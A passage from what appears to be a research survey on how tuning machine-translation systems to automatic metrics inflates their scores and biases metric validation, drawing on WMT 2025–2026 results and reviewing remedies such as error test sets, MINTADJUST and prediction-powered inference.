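| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 (joint 13th) | 5.8 | 60.6 (4th) | 40% |

Shy did better in other pairs. It had the second-highest rating of all entries for English to Czech, Chinese, Russian and Korean. Across the 15 pairs where AutoRank placed it first, its median place among machine systems was fourth. It was the best of the small open systems in ten pairs. Like Tower, it was a good system, although its scores were inflated.

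The Icelandic result shows that an inflated score can have little effect on a validation. AutoRank wrongly places Shy above three better systems, but this accounts for only 3 of its 13 errors among 152 pairs. Most pairs are easy to order because the other systems range from very good to nearly useless. A researcher who looked only at the overall agreement would hardly notice that AutoRank had ranked the wrong system first.

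AutoRank does worse than chance for Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that reference-free metrics would probably fail to detect. The scores of four systems show which metrics failed. Higher is better in every column.

| System | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 judge | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
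| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | −8.5 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

The GPT-4.1 judge and the human raters had the same top five systems, perhaps because the judge's prompt names the target language. But the three trained metrics, which make up most of the average, all favoured Shy. Tuning is only part of the explanation. ONLINE-B, a public translation service, also received a very low human rating (1.7) and a slightly better AutoRank than the GPT-4.1 translation system, although it is not known whether its developers tuned it to these metrics. The metrics fail to recognise the wrong variety of Arabic whichever system produces it, and training on them gives a developer no reason to correct it.

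The Maasai results are another reason for caution about the role of neural metrics. The organisers ranked systems for Maasai and Bhojpuri only by chrF++, which counts shared characters and words, because they did not trust the other metrics for these languages. Shy came first for Maasai too, and neural metrics cannot explain that lead. People rated all the Maasai translations, including the human one, below 10 out of 100.

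### The same model with and without tuning

The 2025 results contain a comparison close to an experiment. The organisers collected translations from Cohere's Command A, and a separate entry, CommandA-WMT, used a version of the same model adapted for the competition. The adapted version had further training on preferred translations, used MBR decoding, and reasoned before answering. People rated both for eight language pairs. The table leaves out Maasai, where both scored below 2.

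| Language pair | AutoRank: original, adapted | Human rating: original, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8, 3.6 | 76.4, 82.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4, 3.9 | 84.0, 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6, 1.3 | 86.4, 88.7 |
| English to Italian | 8.4, 2.6 | 73.2, 75.5 |
| English to Korean | 6.0, 2.9 | −4.7, −4.3 |
| Czech to German | 4.8, 2.1 | 86.8, 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6, 4.1 | 74.0, 34.6 |

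(The Korean ratings are error points with a minus sign, so higher is still better.)

AutoRank improved a lot in all seven pairs. Judging by whether the organisers' rank ranges for the two systems overlap, human ratings clearly improved in three pairs, hardly changed in two, and clearly fell in two. Some of the gain was therefore real, but the metrics overstated it. For English to Ukrainian, people rated the adapted version about the same as Llama 4 Maverick (86.3 and 86.2), but their AutoRanks were 3.9 and 8.8.

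Unlike a comparison of Shy with Gemini, this comparison holds the underlying model constant. It still can't isolate the effect of metrics, because the adapted version also differs in its training data and its use of reasoning. Command A was also one of the two judges. For Egyptian Arabic, it scored the adapted version above the original, while the GPT-4.1 judge and the human raters scored the original higher.

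The other comparisons are weaker because teams chose whether to tune, and those with small models may have had more reason to. Teams also disclosed their methods only in part. Of 36 teams, 11 reported MBR decoding and 9 reported other uses of reference-free metrics, but 3 gave no information, and the makers of commercial models publish little about their training. Even teams that reported neither method may have tuned indirectly, since the organisers supplied CometKiwi scores for filtering the recommended training data. The competition therefore has no clearly untuned group to compare with.

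### How metrics choose the systems that people rate

The organisers could not afford human ratings for all the systems in 2025, so they used AutoRank to choose which ones to have rated. For each language pair they took the eight best "constrained" systems, those with at most 20 billion parameters and openly available weights. They then added the best remaining systems of any kind until they had about 18. AutoRank was the official result for the systems that were not chosen.

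Researchers then validate metrics against the human ratings of the selected systems, so they test metrics on a sample chosen partly by metric scores. In an invented example, six systems compete, and people can rate only the four with the highest metric scores.

| System | Metric score | Human rating, if anyone collected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 85 |
| B | 66 | 80 |
| C | 62 | 75 |
| D | 58 | 70 |
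| E | 40 | 90 |
| F | 38 | 40 |

People rate only systems A to D, and the metric ranks all six pairs of them correctly, so Kendall's *τ* is 1. Across all six systems, *τ* would be 0.47, because the metric would rank E below four systems that E should beat, getting four of the 15 pairs wrong. These errors go undetected because people don't rate E.

Selecting by metric score hides systems that metrics underrate but exposes those they overrate, such as Shy. If the metric had given F a score of 72, F would have replaced D among the four, people would have rated it 40, and *τ* would have dropped to 0. A new metric that correctly gave E a high score, however, would get no credit for it. This is an inference from the selection rule; Kocmi and colleagues did not measure the effect, and could not have without ratings for the systems they left out.

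The Egyptian Arabic results suggest that the risk is real. People rated 18 of the 37 machine systems. Command A, 15th by AutoRank, was the last system to qualify without a place reserved for constrained systems, but it came second among machine systems in the human ranking. AyaExpanse-32B, just behind it with an AutoRank of 8.4 against 8.3, was not rated. IRB-MT was 22nd by AutoRank but had a reserved place, and it came sixth among machine systems in the human ranking. Five systems with better AutoRanks than IRB-MT were not rated. Some of them may have been poor, as were two other systems that got reserved places and received ratings of 2.0 and 3.7.

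Selection can also make metrics look worse than they are, because it restricts the range of scores on AutoRank's own metrics. A metric that played no part in the selection would be less affected. On balance, selection could make any particular metric look better or worse than it is.

Metrics also influenced the choice of texts. For news, speech and social media, the organisers picked documents that a trained model predicted would be hard to translate. People then rated only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This avoids spending money on passages that every system translates similarly. But if all the systems make the same mistake in a passage, their translations of it will be similar, and the passage is more likely to be left out. Shared faults, the main concern of Choshen and Abend, could therefore be less common in the rated sample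 than in the full test set.

### All systems rated in 2026

The organisers changed how they select systems for human evaluation in 2026. In their announcement, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026), they promised human evaluation of all systems with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". The task page (WMT, 2026) allowed exceptions for obviously broken systems, and for the worst unconstrained ones if there were too many entries. The organisers also planned not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

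To keep the cost down, the WMT organisers planned to use the human ratings to decide where to collect more. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer et al., 2026), written by a team that includes WMT organisers, describes such a method. People first rate every system on a few texts. Each system's chance of being chosen for the next rating then depends on its current rank, for example in proportion to 1/rank. With 48 systems, the top system would get 48 times as many further ratings as the bottom one. Because the systems are then rated on different texts, the method estimates each system's quality and each text's difficulty together.

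Under this scheme, System E from the example would get initial ratings however low its metric score, and it would get more if those ratings were good. The drawback for metric validation is that ratings of weak systems are less precise, so a metric's errors in ordering those systems are harder to detect. The organisers also introduced contrastive evaluation, in which a person rates several translations of the same text at once. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists their findings, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", in the programme of the October conference in Budapest.

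Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recomputed results from the released ratings, which cover 48 systems. Translations that people had written from scratch came first across the 16 language pairs they analysed, although such translations existed for only some of the pairs. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a metric ranked the same kind of human translation much lower, with an average place of 13.3 and 20th place in one language pair. People would probably not have rated an ordinary system that came 20th by AutoRank in 2025 unless it held a reserved place. FACET is a single metric and its language pairs are not exactly the same, but selection by metrics could hide this kind of error.

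Kanojia and colleagues also entered their own system, PseudoRef, which consisted of translations selected using a metric. They needed substitute references for language pairs without human ones, so they collected candidates from seven models under various prompts and used MetricX to select one for each document. An earlier version that combined MetricX with CometKiwi had selected about 145 translations in the wrong language, mostly Russian or Ukrainian, so they added a penalty that removed these.

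PseudoRef ranked 13th of 44 when all segments had equal weight and 20th when all documents had equal weight. Its quality depended on which system's translation MetricX had selected. The next table compares PseudoRef with the six strongest competing systems on the same segments.

| Source of the chosen translation | PseudoRef's human rating | Compared with the six strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
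| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4 | 2.1 points behind to 0.9 ahead |
| Open translation models | 65.2 | 14.4 to 17.3 points behind |

The second group of documents was no harder, since Gemini's own competition entry scored about the same on both groups. In many cases, MetricX had scored a much worse translation above one from GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Kanojia and colleagues point out that developers may have tuned the candidate models to the same families of metrics used to choose among them. They did not test this, and the open models may have weaknesses that MetricX misses for other reasons.

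Kanojia and colleagues scored the entries against the substitute references, 23% of which GPT-5.5 had supplied. GPT-5.5 got the highest chrF score of any system but came eighth in the human ranking. The result was similar even though the system had influenced the references rather than the metric.

When humans rate every system, metrics no longer determine which systems get rated, but developers can still tune their systems to metrics. Two of the six strongest systems used related methods. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes "quality-aware training", and *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes choosing among candidate translations by comparing them with one another. The University of Amsterdam's team says its method agrees with human judgments much better than the usual metric-based ways of choosing.

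A validation on the 2026 ratings ranked the metrics in an unusual order. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces these system-level results for eight language pairs. The figures are a form of pairwise accuracy that accounts for how certain each comparison is.

| Metric | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.890 |
| spBLEU, a version of BLEU | 0.885 |
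| COMET, 2022 version | 0.862 |
| XCOMET | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi, 2022 version | 0.724 |

The two overlap metrics beat all three members of the COMET family, which had long matched human judgments better than BLEU did. One would expect this if developers tune mainly to neural metrics and seldom to chrF. But the 2026 competition also added languages with little training data and graded systems on following instructions, and some of its references were edited machine translations. Any of these could have changed the metrics' order even without tuning.

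Tencent's team used the same ratings to validate its own judge, TransRubric, which scored 0.920 at system level. The team had built the judge to measure its models' progress and guide their development, so step 2 of Choshen and Abend's argument applies again. The team validated a version that ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but scored its own translation models with a version that runs on DeepSeek and Qwen models.

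## Remedies and what each one corrects

Some proposed remedies change which outputs people judge, some keep the metric used to tune a system out of that system's evaluation, some correct the scores afterwards, and some repeat the validation as systems change. They differ in which of the three effects they address and in how many human ratings they need.

### Error test sets

Researchers can avoid an unrepresentative pool by constructing pairs of outputs in which one is worse by design. MAEGE does this with annotators' edits to learners' sentences. In translation, researchers usually plant an error and check whether the metric's score falls.

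For *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) used Google Translate to translate 100 sentences from each of ten languages into English, then fixed or replaced translations with critical errors. They altered these translations in 35 ways, changing one thing at a time. One alteration changes "the pain" that a man could not relieve with medication to "the pleasure". A metric passes if it scores the unaltered version higher.

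Of the 14 metrics tested, the trained ones did far better than those that count shared words. But COMET-QE was more sensitive to a repeated or misspelled word than to a wrong name or a completely unrelated translation. This fits the reranking experiments, in which COMET-QE sometimes picked translations unrelated to the source.

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a larger set, with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, and covers 68 kinds of accuracy error. Some examples test whether a metric uses the source text. In one, the German source mentions a female baker, the English reference says only "the baker", and the metric must score "the female baker" above "the male baker". A metric that uses only the reference can do no better than chance.

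A metric can pass a test with one planted error and still be unsafe to tune to. COMET passed such a test for altered numbers in 2021, yet it selected many translations with wrong numbers when the candidates also differed in other ways. Amrhein and colleagues therefore included many pairs in which even the better translation has other errors. They also kept examples that metrics already handle well, because a later metric might do worse on them.

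Planted errors may not resemble the ones that systems really make, which was Kobayashi and colleagues' objection to constructed corrections. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) addresses this by modeling its planted errors on the types that experts found in real translations by language models. This works for known systems, but a system tuned to a new metric may make errors that nobody has seen.

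A similar test can be built for search engines. Dietz and colleagues describe how the design company Canva does this. A language model writes a document, other documents that are similar or dissimilar to it, and queries that a user might enter to find the first document again. The right answer is known from the start, so the test needs no judge or human ratings. Canva still checks promising changes in experiments with real users.

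These tests can expose faults that an ordinary validation hides, but they cannot replace it. An error test set does not show how often each error occurs in practice, so a metric's pass rate does not predict how well it ranks systems. Developers can also tune their metrics to the set. Amrhein and colleagues propose that developers use theirs while building metrics, and *ACES* (2023) reports that the team submitted it again for the following year's competition. If developers adjust their metrics to its 68 kinds of error, good results on the set become weak evidence of how well the metrics detect other kinds.

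### Changing the pool of real outputs

To balance a pool between adequacy and fluency, Shayegh and colleagues synthesised artificial translation systems. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, keep the real systems and give them unequal weights. They describe the balance of a pool as

$$\beta = \frac{\text{variance in adequacy}}{\text{variance in adequacy} + \text{variance in fluency}}$$

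and look for the weights that reach a chosen *β* while staying as close to equal as possible.

Suppose a pool has three systems. P makes no errors, Q has 6 penalty points for adequacy and none for fluency, and R has 3 points for fluency and none for adequacy. With equal weights, the variance is 8 for adequacy and 2 for fluency, so *β* is 0.8. Weights of about 0.46 for P, 0.07 for Q and 0.47 for R reduce *β* to 0.5. But Q then has little influence, and the effective number of systems, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 3 to about 2.3.

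Shayegh and Kazemi tested the method on 11 sets of translation data. They made altered versions of real metrics, for example by mixing in known amounts of the human scores, and checked whether the validation ranked the versions in the right order. For every set, except at extreme values of *β*, reweighting did better than the synthesised systems on at least one of their two measures of quality. Raising *β* also reliably shifted the validation towards metrics that favour adequacy.

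The choice of *β* sometimes determines which metric ranks highest. In Chinese-to-English translation in 2023, versions of MetricX and xCOMET changed places several times as *β* varied, while in English-to-German translation in 2024 their order hardly changed. Shayegh and Kazemi don't claim that any particular value of *β* is unbiased, because nobody knows the true distribution of systems. They suggest that users decide how much adequacy and fluency matter for their purpose.

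Reweighting can't add a behaviour that no system in the pool shows. If every system rewords equally little, rewording has no variance under any weights, and validation can't reveal a metric's fault in scoring it. Reweighting also doesn't fully stabilise the ranking of metrics. Shayegh and Kazemi found that removing systems at random still changes the ranking when *β* is fixed, and that the balance of adequacy and fluency is not the main cause of this instability.

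Human-written outputs add behaviours that system outputs lack. In *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) used them to estimate how much metrics overrate machine outputs. They fitted a statistical model to compare the metric scores of human and machine outputs that had the same human rating. For Chinese-to-English translation, BLEU scored machine outputs 0.62 standard deviations higher than equally good human ones, compared with 0.27 for COMET and 0.13 for COMET-QE. Kasai and colleagues suggest that human writers vary their wording more, and that metrics penalise this when they compare outputs with references.

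This finding concerns a fault that would be hard to see in a pool of similar systems. But human and machine texts differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show whether tuning caused the fault. To test that, organisers would need each team to also submit a version of its system built without metric-based training or selection, and people would have to rate both versions. The two Command A entries in 2025 came close to such a pair. Asking for more such pairs would roughly double the rating work for the teams involved.

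Finally, organisers can stop using metrics to decide which systems people rate, as the translation competition did in 2026 when it dropped AutoRank's preselection. This does not correct for systems that developers had already abandoned because a metric scored them badly.

### Keeping tuning and evaluation apart

The most common advice to developers is to tune with one metric and evaluate with another. Tan and colleagues followed this advice. They used CometKiwi only to select translations, then evaluated the results with five other reference-based metrics and, for English to Japanese, with human ratings as well. For Icelandic, one substitute metric might not have been enough, because the neural metrics missed the foreign words in the translations.

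Pombal and colleagues tested whether a substitute gives better rankings. Using human ratings from the 2024 translation competition, in which Unbabel's Tower system had chosen its translations by COMET, they measured how well each metric ranked Tower against the other systems. Soft pairwise accuracy, the measure they used, compares two *p*-values for each pair of systems, one from the human ratings and one from the metric's scores. Each pair scores 1 minus the difference between the *p*-values, and these scores are averaged over all pairs. A metric therefore does well if it ranks the systems as people do, with about the same statistical confidence.

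| Metric used to evaluate | All pairs with Tower | Tower against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, which Tower had used | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

The strong systems are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. No other metric ranked Tower more accurately than COMET did, even though COMET had the known conflict. The other neural metrics share much of COMET's training data and design, so their errors probably favour many of the same translations. chrF has a very different design but is too inaccurate to help. A substitute must be accurate and unrelated to the metric it replaces, but the neural metrics that agree best with people tend to be related to one another.

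For language-model judges, Dietz and colleagues propose reserving one model, or a whole family of models, for evaluation and barring systems in the competition from using it. They acknowledge that a reserved judge may still share preferences with the systems, because models from different companies learn from overlapping text. As a stronger safeguard, they suggest having several judges vote and excluding any judge related to the system being scored.

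Leaving out related judges means that different panels score different systems. A system is then at a disadvantage if its omitted judge is lenient. Organisers could correct for this by comparing the judges on outputs they have all scored, but they would need to know how lenient each judge is towards unrelated systems.

Organisers can also keep the judge's identity and prompt secret, or rotate judges between competitions. Developers can't tune to the exact judge, and whatever they learn about its faults may be useless a year later. But rotation makes scores from different years hard to compare, and researchers can't use a secret judge between competitions. Dietz and colleagues themselves want the best judge to have an open-source implementation, which conflicts with secrecy. Secrecy also helps only if developers can't guess what is hidden, and the Crucible experiments suggest that language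 models can sometimes predict what an assessor will look for.

Dietz and colleagues did not test any of these safeguards, but they give an example of partial separation in industry. Valence, an AI coaching company, found that its language-model judge rated the coaching as more effective than people did. The company now uses different models for coaching and scoring, and calibrates the scores against conversations that people have labelled.

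These remedies work better if developers disclose which metrics and judges influenced their systems, including any used to filter training data. Disclosure doesn't correct the bias by itself, but organisers need it to choose an unrelated metric or exclude a related judge. Disclosure in the 2025 translation competition was incomplete.

Using one metric for tuning and another for evaluation reduces score inflation and may keep the evaluation metric valid for longer, but it does not correct validation bias. The evaluation metric still needs to be validated, and other metrics that reward similar outputs may have shaped all the systems available for validating it.

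### Adjusting the scores with MINTADJUST

Since a single substitute metric did not help, Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the tuning metric's scores. Their method, MINTADJUST, relies on the usual relation between that metric and several others.

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, such as Tower with greedy decoding.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
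3. Train a model to predict the COMET score from the other four. Pombal and colleagues use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
4. Score the translations of all the competing systems with the same four metrics, and use the model to predict a COMET score for each.
5. Average the predicted scores for each system and rank the systems by them.

Suppose a translation chosen by COMET has a COMET score of 90, but untuned translations with the same scores on the other four metrics usually get about 86. MINTADJUST replaces the 90 with 86. The method needs no human ratings, although Pombal and colleagues used them to check the results.

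The adjustment raises soft pairwise accuracy only slightly. Over all pairs that include Tower, accuracy is 0.8278 with the adjustment and 0.8277 with the original COMET scores. When Tower is compared only with the strong systems, it is 0.6846 with the adjustment and 0.6775 without. Even this larger difference could easily be due to chance, because the comparison includes at most three pairs in each of 11 language directions.

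Other versions did better. The best of 18 combinations of training systems and metrics reached an accuracy of 0.8656 over all pairs. In that version, the model learned from all the other systems in the competition and used only metrics that compare translations with a reference. But Pombal and colleagues compared the combinations on the same human ratings they used to calculate this accuracy, so a fair estimate would need new data. Much of the improvement came from the choice of metrics rather than the prediction model, since averaging the same metrics sentence by sentence gave 0.8457.

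The metrics that MINTADJUST takes as input are inflated too if they are related to COMET. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this, but hope that the inflation is weaker in these metrics and that combining several dilutes it. The method can also remove real improvements. If tuning improved the translations in a way that only COMET detects, the other metrics stay the same and the predicted score does not reflect the improvement.

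To use MINTADJUST, an evaluator must know which metric influenced the system and have comparable translations from systems that metric did not influence. Both conditions become harder to meet as more developers tune to the same family of metrics. MINTADJUST is meant to correct inflated scores and thereby restore some of the lost validity. It does not show whether COMET was well validated to begin with.

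### Measuring which systems a metric favours

Von Däniken and colleagues offer a diagnosis instead of a correction. They compare the curves from scores to ratings described earlier, the common one (*f*<sub>G</sub>) and the separate one for each system *k* (*f*<sub>k</sub>). Both curves may only rise as the score rises. The expected deviation of a system is the average difference between the two over its *N* outputs, where *m*<sub>j</sub> is the metric score of output *j*:

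$$ED(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[f_G(m_j) - f_k(m_j)\big]$$

A positive deviation means the metric overrates the system. The metric's system dependence is the highest deviation minus the lowest. For XCOMET on Chinese to English, it is 2.816 points on the human scale. The most overrated system was NLLB-Greedy and the most underrated was Lan-BridgeMT.

The deviations explain some of the errors in XCOMET's ranking. Human raters ranked NLLB-Greedy last of 15 systems, but XCOMET ranked it 12th. Lan-BridgeMT, which they ranked first, came second in XCOMET's ranking, behind a GPT-4 entry that XCOMET underrated less. ONLINE-A fell from sixth to eighth, even though its own deviation was close to zero, because XCOMET overrated its competitors.

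Unlike an overall correlation, this measure identifies the systems that a metric scores too high or too low relative to the others, so it could show directly how much tuning inflated a score. It works only if the pool also contains systems without that inflation. When every system gains the same amount from tuning, the common curve *f*<sub>G</sub> includes the gain and all the deviations stay near zero. The system dependence is also calculated from only the two most extreme systems, so adding one unusual system can change it a lot.

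The measure requires human ratings for every system, and von Däniken and colleagues had 1,177 rated passages for each. Anyone with that many ratings can rank the systems without the metric. The measure is useful for learning where the metric fails before applying it to systems that nobody has rated.

*Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) defines a related measure for metrics that pick the better of two outputs. It takes one system's margin of wins over the other according to the metric, subtracts the margin according to human judgment, and divides by the number of errors the metric makes. Suppose that people give each of two systems 100 wins and call 100 comparisons a tie. If the metric turns ten of the second system's wins into wins for the first, the margin changes from 0 to 20 and the score is 20/10 = 2, the maximum. With ten such errors in each direction, the score is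 0 and the ranking is unaffected.

The example shows that an inaccurate metric whose errors cancel out can rank systems better than an accurate one whose errors all favour the same system, so accuracy on single outputs is not enough. But because the score is an average per error, one error in 300 comparisons can also give a value of 2. The score therefore needs to be reported with the error rate.

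### Combining metric scores with human ratings

People can rate a small random sample of a system's outputs, and the metric can score all of them. The sample then shows how far off the metric is for that system. In an invented example, the metric averages 0.90 over all outputs. On the sample it averages 0.91, while people's ratings average 0.70. The metric is therefore too high by 0.21, and the corrected estimate is

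$$0.90 + (0.70 - 0.91) = 0.69.$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It removes score inflation without requiring knowledge of how the developers tuned the system. If tuning had added another 0.05 to every metric score, both metric averages would rise by 0.05 and the estimate would still be 0.69. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* proposed a similar correction in 2018.

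Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the method to comparisons between translation systems. For each input, let *Y* be the difference between the two systems' human ratings and *F* the difference between their metric scores. The estimated difference in quality is

$$\hat\delta = \lambda\,\bar F_{\text{unrated}} + \big(\bar Y_{\text{rated}} - \lambda\,\bar F_{\text{rated}}\big)$$

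where the bars stand for averages. The factor *λ* controls how much the metric contributes, and at zero only the human ratings count. For any fixed *λ* the estimate is unbiased, however bad the metric is. The best value depends on how closely *F* follows *Y*, and the two need not be on the same scale.

To test this, Gao and colleagues took six datasets from the 2022 to 2024 translation competitions. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 inputs with human ratings and 800 more with the ratings hidden, then compared the estimates with the average over the full set. Confidence intervals calculated only from the scores of GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The combined intervals came close to 95% and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

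When unrated outputs far outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings a metric saves is about the square of the correlation between *F* and *Y*, so a correlation of 0.6 would save 36%. Gao and colleagues propose validating metrics by the average of this share over all pairs of systems. This average ranks metrics much as segment-level validation does, and quite differently from the usual system-level correlations.

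Validation bias matters less when researchers use metrics in this way. If an unsuitable pool made a metric look better than it is, or if tuning has weakened the metric, a team would need more human ratings than it expected, but its estimate of the system's quality would still be unbiased. Errors by the human raters would remain, and no metric can correct those.

The method depends on a random sample. If people rate only the passages on which the systems differ most by chrF, as in the 2025 competition, the correction applies only to such passages, not to the whole test set. With few ratings, the standard significance test can also produce too many false positives, and Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a more reliable alternative. They estimate *λ* and the uncertainty from the same ratings, which can make the intervals too narrow, and they leave this problem open.

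*Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) corrects pairwise judgments instead of scores. The method uses human ratings to estimate how often the metric picks each system when people prefer the first, prefer the second or see no difference. Suppose the metric picks system A in 90% of the comparisons where people prefer A and in 40% of those where they prefer B. If there are no ties and the metric picks A in 65% of all comparisons, the share *p* in which people prefer A must satisfy 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.65. This gives *p* = 0.5, so people prefer each system equally often even though the metric picks A more often.

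Deriu and colleagues estimate these error rates separately for each pair of systems, so a bias towards one tuned system does not carry over to the others. They also stop collecting ratings for a pair once the difference is clear. On chatbots, summaries and translations, the method needed about half the usual number of human ratings and gave the same result as a purely human evaluation in 95% of cases. Without the correction, metrics agreed with the human result in only about half of the comparisons, and their most common error was showing a difference where human raters found none.

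Neither method helps with the many small decisions developers make between human evaluations. Without human ratings of a new version's outputs, developers cannot correct its metric score.

### Repeating validation as systems change

A validation becomes outdated when systems change, so researchers have to collect new ratings periodically, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for correction systems. Dietz and colleagues propose doing this for search at an annual event they call a "Coopetition". Some teams would submit search systems, others language-model judges, and others would alter documents to try to fool both. People would label a fresh set of results, and the judge that best matched their labels would become the standard until the next round.

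During that year, researchers would develop systems against the new judge, so step 6 of the argument would still apply. But the next round would use new human labels to test the judge on the systems tuned to it. An annual event therefore limits how long a metric's loss of validity goes unnoticed, although it does not prevent the loss.

Kasai and colleagues built leaderboards that accept both systems and metrics. They wanted to close a gap between research on systems and research on metrics. Of the machine translation papers at two 2021 conferences, 68% used only BLEU and 5% used recent metrics such as COMET. A metric's developer submits a program, which the leaderboard runs on all the stored outputs. The leaderboard ranks the metrics by their correlation with expert ratings of single outputs, then ranks the systems using the best metric. When a better metric arrives, the leaderboard uses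 it to rescore the older systems too, so results stay comparable.

The leaderboard also combines three metrics into one score. To test this score fairly, Kasai and colleagues left out each system's human ratings in turn, fitted the combination on the rest, and applied it to the omitted system. The combined score's correlation was 0.61 for Chinese to English, against 0.55 for COMET alone. For summarisation it did worse than COMET (0.29 against 0.41), mainly because one unusual system distorted the fit. With that system removed, the combination did better than COMET. So even a procedure meant to update itself can depend heavily on a single system in the pool.

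The main weakness is that systems and metrics arrive faster than human ratings. The Chinese-to-English leaderboard had 19 systems, but the expert ratings covered only ten of the competition's entries, including human translations. A new system gets metric scores immediately, but it doesn't affect the ranking of metrics until somebody rates its outputs. Developers can also download or reproduce the leading metric and tune their systems to it. Without regular new ratings, that metric would keep ranking highly on the old outputs while developers tuned new systems to its faults.

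The table matches the remedies to the three effects and gives the main requirement of each.

| Remedy | Score inflation | Validation bias | Loss of validity after tuning | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error test sets | No effect | Exposes hidden faults | Warns of faults that tuning could exploit | Carefully made examples |
| Reweighted pools | No effect | Adjusts one known imbalance | No effect | Detailed error ratings |
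| Human-written outputs | No effect | Adds missing kinds of output | No effect | Writers and extra ratings |
| Paired tuned and untuned versions | Measures it | Measures it | Measures it | Two versions of each system, both rated |
| Choosing systems for rating without metrics | No effect | Removes one source | No effect | Ratings for more systems |
| Separate, reserved or rotating metrics and judges | Reduces it if they are unrelated | No effect | May delay it | Disclosure by developers |
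| MINTADJUST | Reduces it slightly | No effect | May offset a little | Untuned systems and a known tuning metric |
| System-dependence measure | Measures differences between systems | No effect | Helps to detect it | Ratings for every system |
| Prediction-powered estimation | Removes it from the estimate | Costs extra ratings but does not bias the estimate | Costs extra ratings but does not bias the estimate | A random rated sample from every system |
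| Repeated validation and joint leaderboards | No effect | Reduces it if the new pool is suitable | Detects it afterwards | Regular new ratings |
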